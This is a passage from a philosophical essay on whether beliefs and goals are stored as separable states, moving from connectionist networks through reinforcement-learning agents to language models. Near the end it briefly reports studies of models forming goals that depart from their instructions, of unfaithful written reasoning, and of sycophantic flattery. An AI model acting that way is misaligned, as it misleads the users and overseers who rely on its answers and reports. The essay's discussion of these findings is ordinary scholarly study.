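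In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich later called this answer a mistake. He had come to think that when a theory is badly wrong about the things it describes, there is usually no fact about whether its words refer to anything, so "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false. If he is right, it is more useful to ask which belief-desire explanations would still hold if our minds turned out to be like Network A.

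### Two goals for one act

The same question arises about goals. If Alice's wish to see her assistant and her wish to send e-mail were stored in all the same weights, as the facts about dogs and cats are, what would make it true that she went to the office because of one wish and not the other?

Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action, even if the beliefs aren't stored in separate parts. As Stich reports it, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialed if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialed even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. We can test whether a goal caused an action the same way, by asking what Alice would have done without the goal.

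| What moves Alice | If she didn't want to see her assistant | If she didn't want to send e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Her assistant, with the e-mail in reserve | She still goes | She still goes |
| The e-mail, with her assistant in reserve | She still goes | She still goes |
| Both, and either would be enough | She still goes | She still goes |
| Both, and neither would be enough | She stays at home | She stays at home |

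The test works in the last row. In the others it implies that neither wish caused the trip, which can't be right, and it gives the same results for three situations that common sense distinguishes. Stich makes this objection using the example of Clouseau. If Clouseau hadn't believed that the train was out of service, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several reasons for what they do.

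We can improve the test by looking at the details of what Alice does. Either wish would explain why she came, but if she walks straight to her assistant's room, talks to him and goes home without touching a computer, her wish to see him explains her route, because without it she would have gone a different way. Such details are often enough in daily life, and a network with shared weights could behave in this way. But if her assistant sits beside the only computer, both wishes may lead to the same movements until she arrives, and she may be called away before she does anything there.

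We could also imagine removing one wish while preventing the other from taking over. If Alice would then have stayed at home, the wish we removed was the one that made her go out. But this test assumes that we can already tell an active wish from one in reserve, which is the distinction we were trying to draw if the two wishes share all their machinery.

We could also measure how much each wish contributed instead of looking for a single cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network's output for going to the office is 0.1 if Alice has neither wish, 0.9 if she has either one alone, and 0.95 if she has both. Removing her wish to see her assistant when she has both lowers the output by only 0.05, while adding it when she has neither raises the output by 0.8. The average of the two is 0.425, and the same calculation gives 0.425 for the wish to send e-mail. These contributions add up to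 0.85, which is the full difference between having both wishes and having neither. But they are equal, whereas on the common-sense view one of the wishes may have contributed nothing.

Experiments on animals face the same difficulty. Suppose a lever gave a rat both pellets and sugar water. If an experimenter made the rat stop wanting the pellets and it pressed as much as before, she couldn't conclude that it had never pressed for pellets, because the sugar water might have been enough to keep it pressing. Changing the means doesn't always help either. Suppose Alice's office is closed, and she goes to a café where she can use the internet and expects to find her assistant. Her behaviour has changed and she has kept a goal, but we still can't tell which of the two goals she was acting on.

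So if Alice's wishes share all their machinery, there may sometimes be no fact about which of them she acted on. Common sense would then be mistaken, but only to a limited extent. Often a person has one reason that matters and would not have acted without it, and in those cases Clark's test gives the right answer whatever the machinery. Even in Alice's case, it would still be true that she wanted two things and believed that going to the office would get her both, and we would only have to give up the claim that one of her wishes played no part in her action.

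### Looking for beliefs in the network

Other replies try to find discrete beliefs in the network. One candidate is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which we can treat as a point in four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these patterns don't last the way beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, and Network A has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while it is processing that proposition.

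Another problem, raised by Stich (1994) in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, is that the pattern for a given input changes gradually during training. This makes it unclear when the pattern begins to represent anything, or whether it represents the input better as the network becomes more accurate. It is also unclear when such a pattern would misrepresent something. Anyone who identifies beliefs with these patterns has to answer such questions, because beliefs can be false.

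A disposition to produce the pattern would last longer than the pattern itself, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when there is no water nearby. But the network's dispositions to produce different patterns come from the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of the claim that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active while his disposition about the hotel was not. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such dispositions are discrete causes, but it shows that they aren't beliefs only if beliefs have to be discrete causes.

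In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark considers whether a region of the space of activity patterns could correspond to a belief, such as the belief that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect this within a single network. Brain damage can take away surprisingly specific abilities, which suggests that what we call one piece of knowledge depends on many systems whose separate roles we would never have guessed. Clark therefore proposes that someone's belief is a fact about her whole body of skills and responses rather than about any item inside her.

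This fits how we usually decide what people believe. We credit someone with knowing about mines because of the many things she can do and say about them, without asking how her brain divides up the task. But Clark also accepts that single beliefs cause single actions, and a whole body of skills is too large to be the cause of one phone call. He therefore needs his test of what the agent would have done without the belief, and that test fails whenever she has another reason that would have led her to do the same thing.

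Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argue against the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation that uses them must be active too. They offer a working network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one representation can be added or deleted even though its storage is distributed.

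Network A itself allows something similar. Input units 9 and 10 are off for all 16 of its propositions, so training never adjusts the eight weights leading from them, and those weights don't affect any of its answers. "Fish have eggs" turns on both units, along with unit 13, which "Fish have fins" uses together with unit 14. If we give unit 9 the same four outgoing weights as unit 14, and set unit 10's four to zero, the hidden units will respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins". The network will then classify the new proposition as true, and its answers to the original 16 will stay the same. It will also classify "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" as false, as it does "Dogs have fins" and "Cats have fins".

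So we can add one more true belief to Network A, and remove it again, without disturbing the rest. The new information is discrete in this way only because nothing else uses those eight weights. It is also more general than a single proposition, because the same change determines the network's answers about eggs in dogs and cats. To remove "Dogs have fur" and leave the other answers alone, we would have to adjust weights that those answers also depend on. Careful retraining might do this, which would make the belief separable from the others even though it has no weights of its own.

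Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a network could contain a hidden discrete code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Researchers now have ways to look for these codes, but in 1990 neither side had much evidence about large networks.

### What common sense is committed to

If common sense doesn't require beliefs to be discrete causes, the network is no threat to it. Dennett's test, for example, requires only that we can successfully predict a creature's behavior by attributing beliefs to it. If passing that test is enough for having beliefs, then, as Stich says, no discovery about a creature's internal mechanism could show that it has no beliefs, as long as it behaved appropriately.

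Egan objects that this changes the meaning of ordinary explanations. When we say that a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, "because" seems to mean what it means when we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Social psychologists also find that people treat beliefs, desires and character traits as causes when they explain behaviour. Dennett could reply that the woman's belief belongs to a real pattern in her behaviour and that citing the pattern is a way of explaining it. This reply works well for smoking but less well for Alice, because both of her wishes belong to real patterns and the question was which of them made her go.

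Bogdan rejects the comparison with a scientific theory. He regards commonsense psychology as a social practice for gathering, using and sharing information about other people, and denies that it is committed to any particular architecture of the mind. The practice does have these uses, but people also use it to make causal claims, as when a court asks why a defendant did something, and those claims can be wrong.

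Egan's view lies between the two. She thinks folk psychology includes the claim that beliefs and desires are internal causes, but no claim about how a brain realises them. By the age of about six, children are good at explaining what people do by what they think and want, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether these states are stored in separate parts of the brain. Folk psychology could still be false in her view. If Martians controlled a robot's limbs and speech remotely, we might predict its behaviour from its supposed beliefs, but those beliefs would not be causing the behaviour.

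The evidence about children shows less than Egan needs. A child who complains that the salt, not the pepper, spoiled her soup may know no chemistry, but her complaint can be true only if salt and pepper can affect the soup separately. Similarly, someone who says that Alice's e-mail had nothing to do with her trip may have no opinion about brains, but the claim can be true only if there is some difference in Alice between a wish that affects what she does and one that doesn't. Egan is right that the difference need not be one of location, just as soprano and bass voices differ in pitch though they travel through the same air.

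Egan also discusses an argument by the philosopher Martin Davies that doesn't depend on which belief was active. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that both are unmarried. Davies thinks common sense explains both inferences by the thinker's grasp of what a bachelor is, and that this requires a single inner state that helps cause both. Distributed networks often have no such state. In an example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the patterns that stand for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have a family resemblance, but no single pattern for coffee occurs in both.

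This bears on the argument that a goal survives a change of means. If hunger for pellets took one form in a rat's brain when it faced a lever and a slightly different form when it faced a chain, nothing exactly the same would persist when the rat went from one to the other. Egan replies to Davies that common sense includes no view about how people's grasp of a concept works inside them. For goals, a more direct answer is to check whether the two forms of hunger change together. If they always did so when the rat ate its fill or when pellets made it ill, we would have good reason to count them as one state that takes various forms. If making pellets unwanted in front of the lever had no effect in front of the chain, we would have good reason to count them as two.

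### Mirrored structure and the language of thought

Hurley would reply that it is a mistake to look for Alice's reasons in her weights at all. She distinguishes the personal level, at which we make sense of what someone does by her reasons, from the subpersonal level, at which we describe the mechanisms that make this possible. She thinks both descriptions can be true even if their parts don't correspond, because a complex system can change smoothly at one level and abruptly at the other. For instance, Alice might suddenly decide to go to the office while the activity in her brain shifted gradually. So failing to find one inner item for each wish would not show that she had no wishes.

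Hurley's point about levels is convincing, but it doesn't solve the problem of two goals. She accepts that acting for a reason is more than acting in the presence of one, and that the reason must cause the action "in the right way". Alice has both wishes when she sets out, and at the personal level both make sense of the trip. If only one of them caused it, something else must distinguish them. Hurley could look for this in Alice's behaviour and in what she would do in other circumstances, but the case was designed so that these might not be enough. If they aren't, Hurley would have to say either that there is no answer to which wish caused the trip or that the answer depends on the mechanism after all.

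Minds might also turn out to have the matching structure that Hurley says they don't need. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum revive Fodor's idea that we think in an inner language. They defend it with evidence from perception, infants, animals and quick, intuitive judgments in adults, which they chose because these areas seem the least like language. The first feature they list as making a system of representation language-like is discrete constituents. You can delete "square" from the sentence "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" in place, but in a picture of a pink square, the same part shows both the colour and the shape.

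The other properties on their list mostly concern what a system can do with these constituents:

- A constituent stays the same when its role changes, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- A predicate can apply to a subject to make something true or false.
- There are logical symbols such as "not" and "or".
- The representations are available for many inferences, without help from a spoken language.
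- They can stand for abstract categories, such as bottles in general, without showing any particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the six properties of a language of thought tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a mind makes the others more likely. They don't claim that every language of thought needs all six. The opponents they name include Papineau and Dickinson, who explain what rats know by dispositions or associations. If the evidence supports a language of thought even in animals, explaining the rat's lever pressing by linked associations may leave something out.

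This is the most direct challenge to the idea that human minds are like Network A, since it concerns how minds work and not just what common sense assumes. It is less decisive about goals. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that the same mind may also contain associations, images and systems like deep neural networks, so a person might think in discrete symbols but store what she knows and wants in shared weights. "See my assistant" and "send e-mail" might then be separate sentences while Alice was thinking about them, but be stored in the same weights when she wasn't. If she had only the first in mind when she decided to go, that would make it true that she went in order to see her assistant. If she set off out of habit, or without thinking about either, we could not use a language of thought to tell which wish had moved her unless she also stored her wishes separately.

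## Reinforcement learning agents and language models

Anyone who builds a reinforcement learning agent decides what it stores, whereas we don't know how Alice stores her wishes. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Programmers have found several ways to build such agents. These methods differ in whether the agent stores the value of an outcome separately from how to get it.

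### A lever, a chain and three agents

Suppose a simulated rat is in a box with a lever and a chain. Pressing the lever opens a door on the left to a compartment with a pellet, which is worth 1. Pulling the chain opens a door on the right to a compartment with sugar, which is worth 0.8. Three agents could control the rat, and each has had plenty of practice in the box.

The value agent stores one number for each action in each place. It uses Q-learning, a method that Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes in detail. After each action it calculates an error:

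error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

- Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action a that the agent has just taken in place s.
- R is the reward it received.
- Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the place it has now reached.
- γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. We can set it to 1, so that they count in full.

The agent then moves Q(s, a) in the direction of the error. When the rat first finds a pellet, the value of eating in the left compartment rises. The next time the rat presses the lever, it gets no immediate reward but reaches a place where it can do something valuable, so the value of pressing rises too. Eventually the agent stores 1 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, but no record that the lever leads to a pellet.

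The planning agent stores a model of the box. One table records where each action leads, and another records what the rat finds in each place and how much it is worth. Butlin's example of this design is R-Max, an algorithm from 2002. It adds up the reward along every path of a fixed number of steps, then takes the first step of the path with the highest total.

The forecasting agent stores how much of each food it expects to get after each action, and separately stores what each food is worth. Computer scientists call this kind of forecast a successor representation. The agent combines the two when it chooses:

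value of an action = (expected pellets × value of a pellet) + (expected sugar × value of sugar)

For the lever, this gives (1 × 1) + (0 × 0.8) = 1. When it chooses, the agent doesn't work through the steps between the lever and the pellet, because its forecast already summarizes where they lead.

All three agents press the lever. Now suppose the rat eats a pellet outside the box and finds it disgusting, so that a pellet is worth 0. Or suppose pellets keep their value, but an experimenter puts the rat directly into the left compartment, where it finds that the pellets are gone. In either case, we return the rat to the lever and chain and watch what it does first.

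| Agent | Pellets have become worthless | The left compartment is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Value agent | Lever 1, chain 0.8: presses the lever | Lever 1, chain 0.8: presses the lever |
| Planning agent | Lever 0, chain 0.8: pulls the chain | Lever 0, chain 0.8: pulls the chain |
| Forecasting agent | Lever 0, chain 0.8: pulls the chain | Lever 1, chain 0.8: presses the lever |

The value agent has to press the lever to learn that doing so is no longer worthwhile. If it corrects each stored value by the full error, it presses twice for the worthless pellets before switching to the chain. The first press produces no error, because the agent still stores a value of 1 for eating in the left compartment. Eating the pellet reduces that value to 0, and the second press then reduces the lever's value. When the compartment is empty, the agent needs only one press, because it has already learnt that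 there is nothing to eat there.

The forecasting agent adapts at once when pellets lose their value, but not when the route to them changes. It has seen the empty compartment, but its forecast for the lever is stored separately, and it corrects that forecast only after pressing the lever again. An agent can therefore be flexible about goals without being equally flexible about means. The reverse is possible too. If a programmer fixed the value of a pellet at 1, the planning agent would avoid an empty compartment but keep seeking pellets that disgusted it.

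The forecasting agent has fully separable states by the standard of the argument in steps, since its values and its forecasts can each change while the other stays the same. But it cannot combine separate facts about the route. Real rats could therefore pass the devaluation test without planning, as a forecasting agent would. A forecasting agent would also pass Hammond's test with free water, because his rats could press the lever under the new arrangement and learn directly that pressing made no difference. To find out whether a rat plans, an experimenter would have to change a later part of the route, let the rat discover the change away from the lever, and then see what it does when it first returns.

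The forecasting agent isn't completely flexible about goals either. Suppose the left compartment also contains a bowl of water, which the rat has always walked past on its way to the pellet. When the rat becomes thirsty, the forecast for the lever includes a pellet but no water, because the forecast is based on what followed the rat's usual behaviour. A planning agent with the bowl in its model would press the lever and drink the water.

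### When a learner is an agent

Computer scientists call all three of these systems agents. Butlin agrees, and tries to explain why a spam filter is not an agent even though it also learns. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning has to establish the connection between them. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because red pellets taste good. Dretske would say that the state has become a belief that a red pellet is there, and that it causes the pecking because of what it is about.

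Butlin objects that an image classifier would meet this standard. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learnt to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it might correlate with pictures of pandas, and training would have connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. But AlexNet isn't trying to achieve anything. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each picture, and no answer affects which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's feedback is only the amount of reward it got, and its actions affect the situations it faces later, so it may have to give up some reward now to get more later.

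Butlin holds that something is an agent if and only if it has learnt to produce some of its outputs selectively, and the learning was sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the learning responded to how outputs affect later inputs, and served to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole series of actions. The value agent qualifies because Q-learning passes credit for the pellet back to the action that led to it. The chess program that brings its queen out early doesn't qualify, because its designer supplied everything it uses to plan and it has learnt nothing. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the value agent move for move doesn't qualify either, even if nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

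The copy shows that Butlin's account is about where behaviour came from. This makes sense for an account of agency, but we can't use it to determine how a system now stores its goals and means. If the copy happened to have exactly the same numbers as the original, any conclusion about separable states in one would be true of the other.

Butlin also excludes most systems that solve "bandit" problems, in which a system learns which of several actions brings the most reward but its choices never change its situation. Our box would be a bandit problem if the lever dropped a pellet straight into the rat's mouth and the chain did the same with sugar. It would be odd to say that a real rat in such a box wasn't acting. Butlin could answer that the rat's way of learning would take account of later effects if there were any, whereas a system built only for bandit problems might be unable to.

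A year later, Butlin (2023) distinguished more than one level of agency in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The planning agent shows why the second claim is appealing. It pulls the chain because the chain leads to sugar and sugar is worth 0.8, and it uses a record of each fact when it chooses, whereas the value agent uses only a number for the lever and a number for the chain.

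The forecasting agent is harder to classify. It doesn't search, but it uses a forecast and a value, which correspond quite closely to the belief and desire in a practical syllogism. If acting for a reason means acting on a goal and a view about how to reach it, forward search seems to be one way to do that, but not a requirement.

### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, go further and argue that even a value agent can act with intent. Model-free agents, such as the value agent, have no model of what their actions lead to. Ashton and Franklin compare them to people thinking quickly and intuitively, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. People often do things intentionally without deliberating first, so a lack of planning doesn't by itself show a lack of intent. Ashton and Franklin also argue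 on practical grounds that laws against offences that depend on intent, such as fraud, would be unenforceable against algorithms if we refused to look for intent in them.

Ashton and Franklin start with the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that an agent wants whatever its rewards favour. If training made the agent more likely to press a lever because pressing led to pellets, they think we could say that it believes pressing brings pellets and acts on that belief. But they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", because a model-free agent can't predict what its action will do.

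Duff also proposed a test of failure, on which a person intends the results without which she would consider her action a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest that we could look for something like disappointment in an agent that stores how much reward it expects. The value agent has something like this. If it presses the lever and finds the left compartment newly empty, it gets an error of −1 where it would have eaten. But it would get the same error if it found a worthless pellet there, and no error if it found some other food worth 1. The test therefore shows at most that the agent was after reward, not that it was after a pellet.

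Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment it learnt in. The training record would show that pressing the lever produced pellets, even though the agent kept no record of this. This is a reasonable way to find out what the pressing is for, and it resembles the view of Butterfill's Teleologist, who finds an agent's reason in the history of its behaviour. But the information about pellets remains outside the agent, so the agent can't use it to stop pressing when pellets are no longer worth having.

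Psychologists have often used value agents to model habits and planning agents to model goal-directed action, because devaluing an outcome immediately affects only the planning agent. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that habits involve stored values at all. They want to revive an older view that a habit grows because an animal repeats an action, whether or not the action turns out well. They also note that habits and goal-directed actions depend on fairly distinct brain circuits, but researchers who looked for model-free and model-based learning found that the two largely overlap, mostly in areas that support goal-directed action.

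In their alternative, a habit system strengthens whatever the animal does in a given situation, including what its goal-directed system makes it do. They simulated an animal that earned a reward half the time for action A and never for action B, and they reversed the odds after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon rated B higher. The habit system favoured A until the animal had been choosing B consistently, long after the reversal.

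When an animal keeps working for food it no longer wants, it may be relying on an out-of-date value or on no value at all. An experimenter could try to tell which by letting it continue to earn and eat the food. An animal relying on a stored value would soon lower its value for pressing the lever, whereas a habit of the kind Miller and colleagues describe would get stronger with every press until something else made the animal stop. They classify both model-free and model-based learning as possible kinds of goal-directed control because both use values. They are right that the two share this, but their classification makes "goal-directed" cover agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on which outcome they want. A model-free agent adjusts to how rewarding pressing has been, which is different from pressing in order to get a pellet.

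### Looking for goals inside a network

We know what each of our three agents stores because we gave them labelled tables, but trained networks don't come with labels. DQN, a 2015 system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, learnt to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and inspecting its weights doesn't show which of them concern winning. Researchers have therefore tried to detect goals from a system's behaviour or its internal states.

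Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither method can measure goals objectively. They examine a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads for the cheese from anywhere in a maze scores highly for wanting cheese. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching hard for it from one that is wandering about. And if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, the measure needs a further rule to stop us from concluding that the mouse wants to be swallowed.

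These cases show that a measure of goals needs to separate what a system is trying to do from what it can do. Rajcic and Søgaard mention one attempt, by Everitt and colleagues, who first test a system's abilities and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

Their other objection to behavioural measures is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or the protein in it, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. We can settle some of these questions by changing the situation, just as having someone else open the box showed whether the child wanted it open or wanted to cut it open herself. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse is just as keen, it wasn't after cheese in particular. But there will always be finer distinctions that no test has covered, and the mouse may have no state that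 settles them, which makes its goal somewhat vague. It doesn't follow that the goal depends on who is watching, since the mouse's response to the bread is the same for every observer.

To test the internal method, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating points from two clusters, but the clusters differed between tasks. They then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's raw weights alone which task it had learnt. Neither a linear nor a non-linear probe did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. Networks can implement one goal in so many ways that, for most problems, a probe can't tell most pairs of goals apart.

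The result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the information was missing. If you gave each network a few points from both tasks, you could usually tell from its answers which task it had learnt, and those answers depend only on its weights and the points. By Kirsh's test, the information was implicit because the probes couldn't readily use it. If the networks had more than one layer, part of the difficulty may have come from the format. Two such networks can give identical answers even if their middle units are in a different order, or if one has larger weights in one layer and smaller weights in the next. In a linear network, multiplying the layers together would remove these differences, and a probe might do better with the product.

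It is also doubtful that these networks had goals. They learnt to sort points as AlexNet learnt to sort pictures, and on Butlin's account this kind of learning isn't enough to make something an agent. The experiment bears on the task of finding out what a network has learnt to do, which is related to finding its goals but easier to define.

The argument that one goal can have many implementations doesn't depend on the experiment, and it is a good reason not to expect a single probe to work on every system. It is less of a problem when we study a single system. Two people may store their wish for coffee quite differently, and each could still have a state that makes her look for coffee by whatever means are available. A researcher could look for such a state in one network by altering a likely candidate and checking whether the network stops using all the routes it has learned to the goal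 but can still use them for other things.

Some systems may not represent their goals explicitly. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked a mouse's progress through a task rather than which goal it was heading for. They take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learnt to look for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow, so its cheese-seeking depends on cheese being the yellow thing in its surroundings. We could test whether the mouse is seeking cheese or something yellow by giving it a yellow block and a piece of white cheese. Until somebody does, its internal state fits both descriptions.

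### A goal in the prompt

In a language model, part of the goal may be easy to find because somebody typed it into the prompt. Suppose you ask a language model assistant to book a table for four at an Italian restaurant on Friday. It tries the nearest one, finds that it is full, and books another. The plan has changed, but your request in the prompt has not. If you then decide you would prefer Thai food, the request changes, but the assistant can still use what it learned about the booking site, such as that it requires a phone number. The goal and the information about means are in separate pieces of text, and either can change while the other stays the same.

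However, the same sentence might occur in a short story that you want the assistant to proofread. The assistant should then correct the commas without booking a table. Whether the sentence is a goal depends on how the trained network responds to it in context, just as the words "win the game" in a chess program's memory would do nothing without a rule that acted on them. Booking the table may also be a means to a more general goal that the model acquired in training, such as carrying out users' requests, and that goal need not be written in the prompt.

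We can't always tell from the prompt what the assistant is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard mention studies of language models' written reasoning, some of which found models forming goals that departed from their instructions. They add that interpreting this reasoning takes a good deal of subjective judgement. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) also warns in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that written reasoning is often "unfaithful". In a 2023 study he cites, models often gave false reasons for their answers. Written reasoning is also likely to omit some of what affected the answer.

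Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent. Its predictions don't affect which words come next in training, so it can't learn to say one thing in order to make something else possible later. But he noted that developers had already begun to train language models further by reinforcement learning. Chalmers describes more recent systems trained by reinforcement learning on whole chains of reasoning, where earlier steps affect later ones and the reward depends on the outcome. If the training works like this, his account implies the same about the model as about the value agent, at least for the outputs that this training shaped.

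### Finding wants in behaviour and inside the model

When a person gives helpful answers, we assume that she wants to help and believes her words will do so. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether the same explanation applies to a language model that produces similar answers. For interpretationists, who follow Dennett, the answer depends on whether attributing beliefs and desires to the model makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

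Lederman and Mahowald discuss a puzzle about names. If a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, it is hard to see how it could refer to something nobody has written about. Yet a model can make up a name for a new thing and go on using it. They point out that an interpretationist has a simple solution, because she may hold that the model has the attitudes needed to refer to something. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what the models produce is meaningless, because words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Both sides connect reference or meaning with the speaker's states of mind, so their disagreement largely depends on whether it is more obvious that a chatbot's sentences mean something or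 that the chatbot has no intentions.

Even if we accept interpretationism, it can be hard to say what a model wants. Suppose a user proudly says that seven times eight is 54. A model that wants its users to know the truth should correct him, while a model that wants its users' approval might congratulate him. In most conversations the two would behave alike, since people usually approve of correct answers, so an interpretationist needs to look for cases like this one, where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. If a model corrects some users and flatters others, depending on how they phrase things, there may be no simple answer to the question of what it wants.

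Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both the model's internal states and its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions set by several theories of representation, including the theories that a state represents what it carries information about and that its content depends on its function. This is evidence that models have inner states that could be beliefs, but it doesn't show which of those states, if any, are desires.

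Chalmers wants to answer that question by examining a model's mechanisms. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would list everything important that an AI system believes, wants or expects as it runs. In his example, the log for a chess program might look like this:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence: moving the queen to f8 will win.
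- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

The labels matter as much as the contents, because "There will be an earthquake" could be something a system expects or something it is trying to bring about, and a log that recorded only the content wouldn't distinguish the two. Chalmers would also like the log to record which attitudes helped to produce which others. Such a log for Alice would show whether her wish to see her assistant or her wish to send e-mail had led to her decision, which Clark's test couldn't show.

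Existing methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then used probes to work out from its activity which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network made moves that suited a white piece. They could train the probes because they knew where the pieces were. For goals, we usually have nothing similar to check against, because we don't already know what the system is trying to do.

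In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave matching travel advice. But when others gave such a model the opening "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the change was narrower than a change of belief would be in a person. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to redescribe one model's activity with 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they turned it up the model kept talking about the bridge. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this unit might correspond to a goal of flattering people, but it might equally reflect a trait, since people can flatter others without having the idea of flattery in mind.

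Chalmers doesn't think a system needs a language of thought to have beliefs and goals, or that its architecture has to be built around them. He is even willing to say a thermostat has a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. But he expects anything with beliefs and desires to act mostly in ways it believes will get it what it wants. So a researcher can't identify an inner state as a desire without knowing what it leads the system to do.

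In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that the study of language models should be grounded in behaviour. Their main objection to studying models' internals is that methods for matching inner states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to give us the results we need. The evidence about the Eiffel Tower and sycophancy largely supports them. But behaviour alone can mislead us, as Block's machine shows, because a stored list of replies could seem to have the same wants as a system that worked its replies out. To find out whether goals and means are separate inside a model, we need to change something inside it and see how its behaviour changes across many different tasks.

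Chalmers has since moved closer to the interpretationists, at least in his terminology. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) says the systems we talk to are at least "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Whether a system has a quasi-belief depends on how it behaves, and Chalmers leaves open whether language models also have real beliefs and desires. We can say that the restaurant assistant quasi-wants to book a table, and predict what it will do, without deciding whether it really wants anything. But when we find that a model has a quasi-desire, we learn nothing about how it stores that quasi-desire.

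Chalmers also argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the computer it runs on. This affects where we should look for goals and means. Thousands of people may be using the same model at once, with your assistant trying to find a table while someone else's tries to fix a spreadsheet. Both assistants get their knowledge of English and of how websites work from the same weights, but the request for a table occurs only in your conversation. So the goal you gave your assistant can disappear when the conversation ends, while most of what it used to pursue that goal remains available to the others.
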